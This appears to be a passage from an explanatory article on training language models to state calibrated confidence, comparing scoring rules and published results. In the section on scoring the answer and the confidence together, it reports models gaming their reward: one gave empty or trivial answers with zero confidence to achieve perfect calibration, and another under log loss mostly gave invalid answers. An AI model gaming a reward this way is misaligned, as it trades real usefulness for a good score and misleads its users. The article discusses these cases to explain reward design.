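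The researchers trained three tuned models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer to each. Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other sets, covering trivia, school mathematics, questions that require unstated reasoning steps, and common misconceptions. The table shows each score before and after training:

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other four sets | AUROC, other four sets |
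|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Llama's calibration on HotpotQA improved greatly, but Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on. The proof describes the numbers that would minimize the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The models also became slightly less accurate on most of the question sets. For example, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36.2% to 33.2%.

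### Scoring the answer and the number together

If training can change the answers as well as the confidence, penalizing only the stated confidence can favor wrong answers. A model that gives its best guess at a railway date and correctly states a 30% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.21. A model that gives an obviously wrong date and states 0% receives no penalty. Damani and colleagues tried training with only this penalty, starting from a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which reduced its ECE to a perfect 0 but also reduced its accuracy to 0.

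Their solution adds one point for a right answer:

reward = 1 − (*c* − 1)² if the answer is right, and −*c*² if it is wrong

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is still *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². A date with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns 0.01. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's real chance of being right.

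The same method can fail if log loss replaces squared error, because log loss has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then score 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would still score 0. Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which the model was usually unsure. The log-loss version nearly always gave an invalid answer, while the squared-error version kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The log-loss version behaved normally on HotpotQA, so the problem doesn't always occur. Pre-training avoids it because the model doesn't choose the answers it is scored on.

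The main experiment started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model reasoned about each question, answered it, discussed what could be wrong with the answer, and then stated its confidence as a number.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
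|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate numbers | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Scoring the number barely reduced accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the written discussion of doubts. Without the discussion, the model trained with the reward still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Asking the model trained only for right answers to write such a discussion lowered its ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34. The method also worked well on OLMo-2-7B, where the ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.38, but less well on Qwen3-8B, where it was 0.23 instead of 0.36.

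*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. Since 1 − (*c* − 1)² = 2*c* − *c*², this is the same reward written differently, so the study is a further test of it. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

They also compared the reward with simpler remedies on five sets of factual questions. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69.4% of the model's wrong answers still had a stated confidence above 50%. Training the model to copy confidence labels lowered that share to between 7% and 9% but made its answers less accurate. Training with the reward brought the ECE to 0.036 and the share to 3.2%, and it improved accuracy.

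In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, it earns an average of 3.5*p* with the marker and 7*p* − 2 without it, so using the marker scores higher when *p* is below about 57%. This reward can teach a model to warn about doubtful answers, but the warning is the same whether the chance of being right is 50% or 5%.

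### A pre-registered failure

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to improve the stated confidence of the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, but his first attempt made it worse. He had preregistered the method and the criteria for judging it, so the paper reports this failure as well as his later attempt to fix it.

Before training, Gemma stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and turned the number of right answers into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model with ordinary log loss to give its most common answer followed by the label. To avoid teaching it false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right.

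After this training, the AUROC was 0.509, near-maximum confidence was slightly more common than before, and accuracy had fallen from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered plan called for the project to stop.

The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Gemma had answered 963 of the 2,000 questions correctly all ten times, and all of these passed the filter, so at least 87% of the remaining labels were 95%. The best strategy under log loss was to write 95% for almost every question. The filter had recreated the railway example, in which the writers were always right and usually wrote "certain". Training on a model's own results works only if those results include its mistakes, so replacing log loss with squared error would not have helped much. A model trained only on right answers does best under squared error by stating 100%.

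Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and this time the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on labels shuffled at random among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on the labels matching the answers and not just on learning the format.

The rescued model had learned to sort its answers into two groups rather than to state calibrated probabilities. Of 1,000 test answers, it gave 494 a confidence of 5% and 498 a confidence of 95%. The answers were right 22.3% of the time in the first group and 77.1% in the second, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. This is expected from the labels, since Gemma had been right either every time or never on 85% of the training questions.

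Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. Since it fell by almost the same amount with and without the filter, the wrong answers in the training set were probably not the cause. The labels were based on the model's accuracy before training, so after the fall they no longer described the model accurately. Cacioli didn't register the repaired method in advance and tested it on one model with one random seed, so he treats the result as exploratory.

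### Whether the estimate was already there

As with P(IK), success here shows that training can teach a model to state a usable estimate of whether its answers are right, not that pre-training had already done so. In Damani and colleagues' study, the base model's stated numbers had an AUROC of only 0.54.

The training might have created the estimate itself, since a few thousand marked answers could teach a model to recognise likely mistakes. But several comparisons suggest that much of the information already existed:

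- Li and colleagues measured P(True) for Llama before their training. Its average AUROC over the five question sets was 0.669, almost the same as the 0.674 of the stated numbers after training. The stated numbers had started at 0.592. P(True) was poorly calibrated, however, with an average ECE of 0.343 compared with 0.108 for the trained numbers.
- They also left Llama unchanged except for a new final layer that read its activations and predicted confidence. Its average AUROC was 0.656, nearly as high as after training the model itself.
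- Cacioli trained a simple classifier on Gemma's activations before changing the model. It had an AUROC of 0.805, higher than the 0.774 that the stated numbers reached after the successful training.

In these cases, training seems mostly to have taught the model to use information it already had when writing its confidence, and to have corrected the overall level of the stated number. Guo and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after training and reached a similar conclusion. At the point where the model writes its confidence, the overall pattern of similarities between activations hardly changed in any layer. This fits the idea that training adjusted an existing estimate, though such a broad measure could miss small changes that matter.

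Llama and Gemma were tuned models, so their information about correctness could have come from tuning as well as from pre-training. GPT-3's improvement with 50 examples is better evidence about pre-training because that version of GPT-3 was a base model.

These results are compatible with the imitation view, which predicted that training would have to compare the stated number with the model's own results. The small amount of training needed also supports part of the self-assessment view, that the model has a good estimate available. But training improved the stated number's AUROC by more than correcting its level would require, which suggests that the number did not fully use that estimate before training.

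### Transfer to new subjects

Lin and colleagues changed the type of arithmetic but left other subjects, such as history and biology, to future work. The newer studies show that the ranking of answers by confidence transfers better than the confidence level itself. After Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on the six other question sets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but it matched the model's accuracy much less closely (ECE 0.21, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA).

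Training with a scoring rule corrects the level of stated confidence only for questions like those in training, partly because average accuracy differs between subjects. Suppose a model learns to state confidence between 40% and 80% on questions where it is right 60% of the time. If it uses the same range on a subject where it is right 20% of the time, its numbers will be far too high, even if they separate right answers from wrong ones just as well.

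Calibration can therefore depend heavily on the training subject. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.075 on mathematics but rose from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA. Training on one subject also doesn't always teach a model to rank correct answers above wrong ones on another. After training on HotpotQA, Llama's AUROC on questions about common misconceptions was only 0.574, perhaps because a model can have little internal sign of doubt about a false claim that many authors repeat.

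A low ECE on a new subject can also be a coincidence. In Damani and colleagues' study, the model trained only for right answers looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions. It stated confidence between 85% and 100%, as it did everywhere else, and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

Cacioli's rescued model improved on MMLU, which was not part of its training. Its AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, and its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Learning to state confidence probably didn't teach the model so many new answers, especially since its accuracy on trivia fell. It had also started replying in a more concise format, which may have helped. The model with shuffled labels showed no such gain, but Cacioli could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 replies, so it isn't a reliable comparison.

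### Its own errors or hard questions

A model can reduce the squared error without assessing individual answers by stating its average accuracy every time. One of Damani and colleagues' comparison models came close to doing this. They started with the model trained for right answers and used the Brier score to train only its discussion of doubts and its stated number. Its accuracy was 62.0% and its ECE was a respectable 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53 and its Brier score was 0.24. Stating 62% for every answer would also give a Brier score of 0.24.

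The next possibility is that the model learns which kinds of question it finds hard. Lin and colleagues' labels trained GPT-3 to do this, because every answer in a sub-task had the same label. The labels came from GPT-3's own results, so they reflected what was hard for that model, but they did not train it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same kind of problem.

Li and colleagues scored the model's confidence in individual answers, but much of what it learned may be about the questions rather than its particular answers. When they asked the trained Llama for its confidence before it answered, its average AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.674 when it answered first. The difference was larger on school mathematics, 0.624 against 0.701, presumably because the model can't assess a calculation it hasn't done yet. A model may sometimes work out an answer before writing it, so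 confidence stated first may not depend only on the question.

Llama was also trained to rate answers from GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the question, the answer and what it had learned about GPT-4o's mistakes. This training can therefore produce useful confidence scores without any self-assessment. The comparison is uneven, though, because GPT-4o was not trained on its own results.

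Damani and colleagues provide some evidence that their model's stated confidence depended on its solution as well as the question. Its confidence varied noticeably more across 16 solutions to the same question than across 16 assessments of a single solution. On HotpotQA, its confidence in the different answers to a question also added up to about 1, as it should when only one can be right. If its confidence had depended only on the question's difficulty, every answer would have received the same number, and the total would have grown with the number of answers. On other subjects the total was often above 1, so the model was sometimes confident in contradictory answers.

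A more direct test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Researchers could sample many answers, keep the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and calculate the AUROC separately for each question. This would hold difficulty constant, so a model whose confidence reflected only question difficulty would score 0.5. Researchers could also train two models of similar accuracy on each other's results as well as on their own, extending the comparison that Kadavath and colleagues made for P(IK). If a model predicted its own mistakes no better than the other model's, it would have learned about the questions and answers, but nothing that required access to its own internal state.
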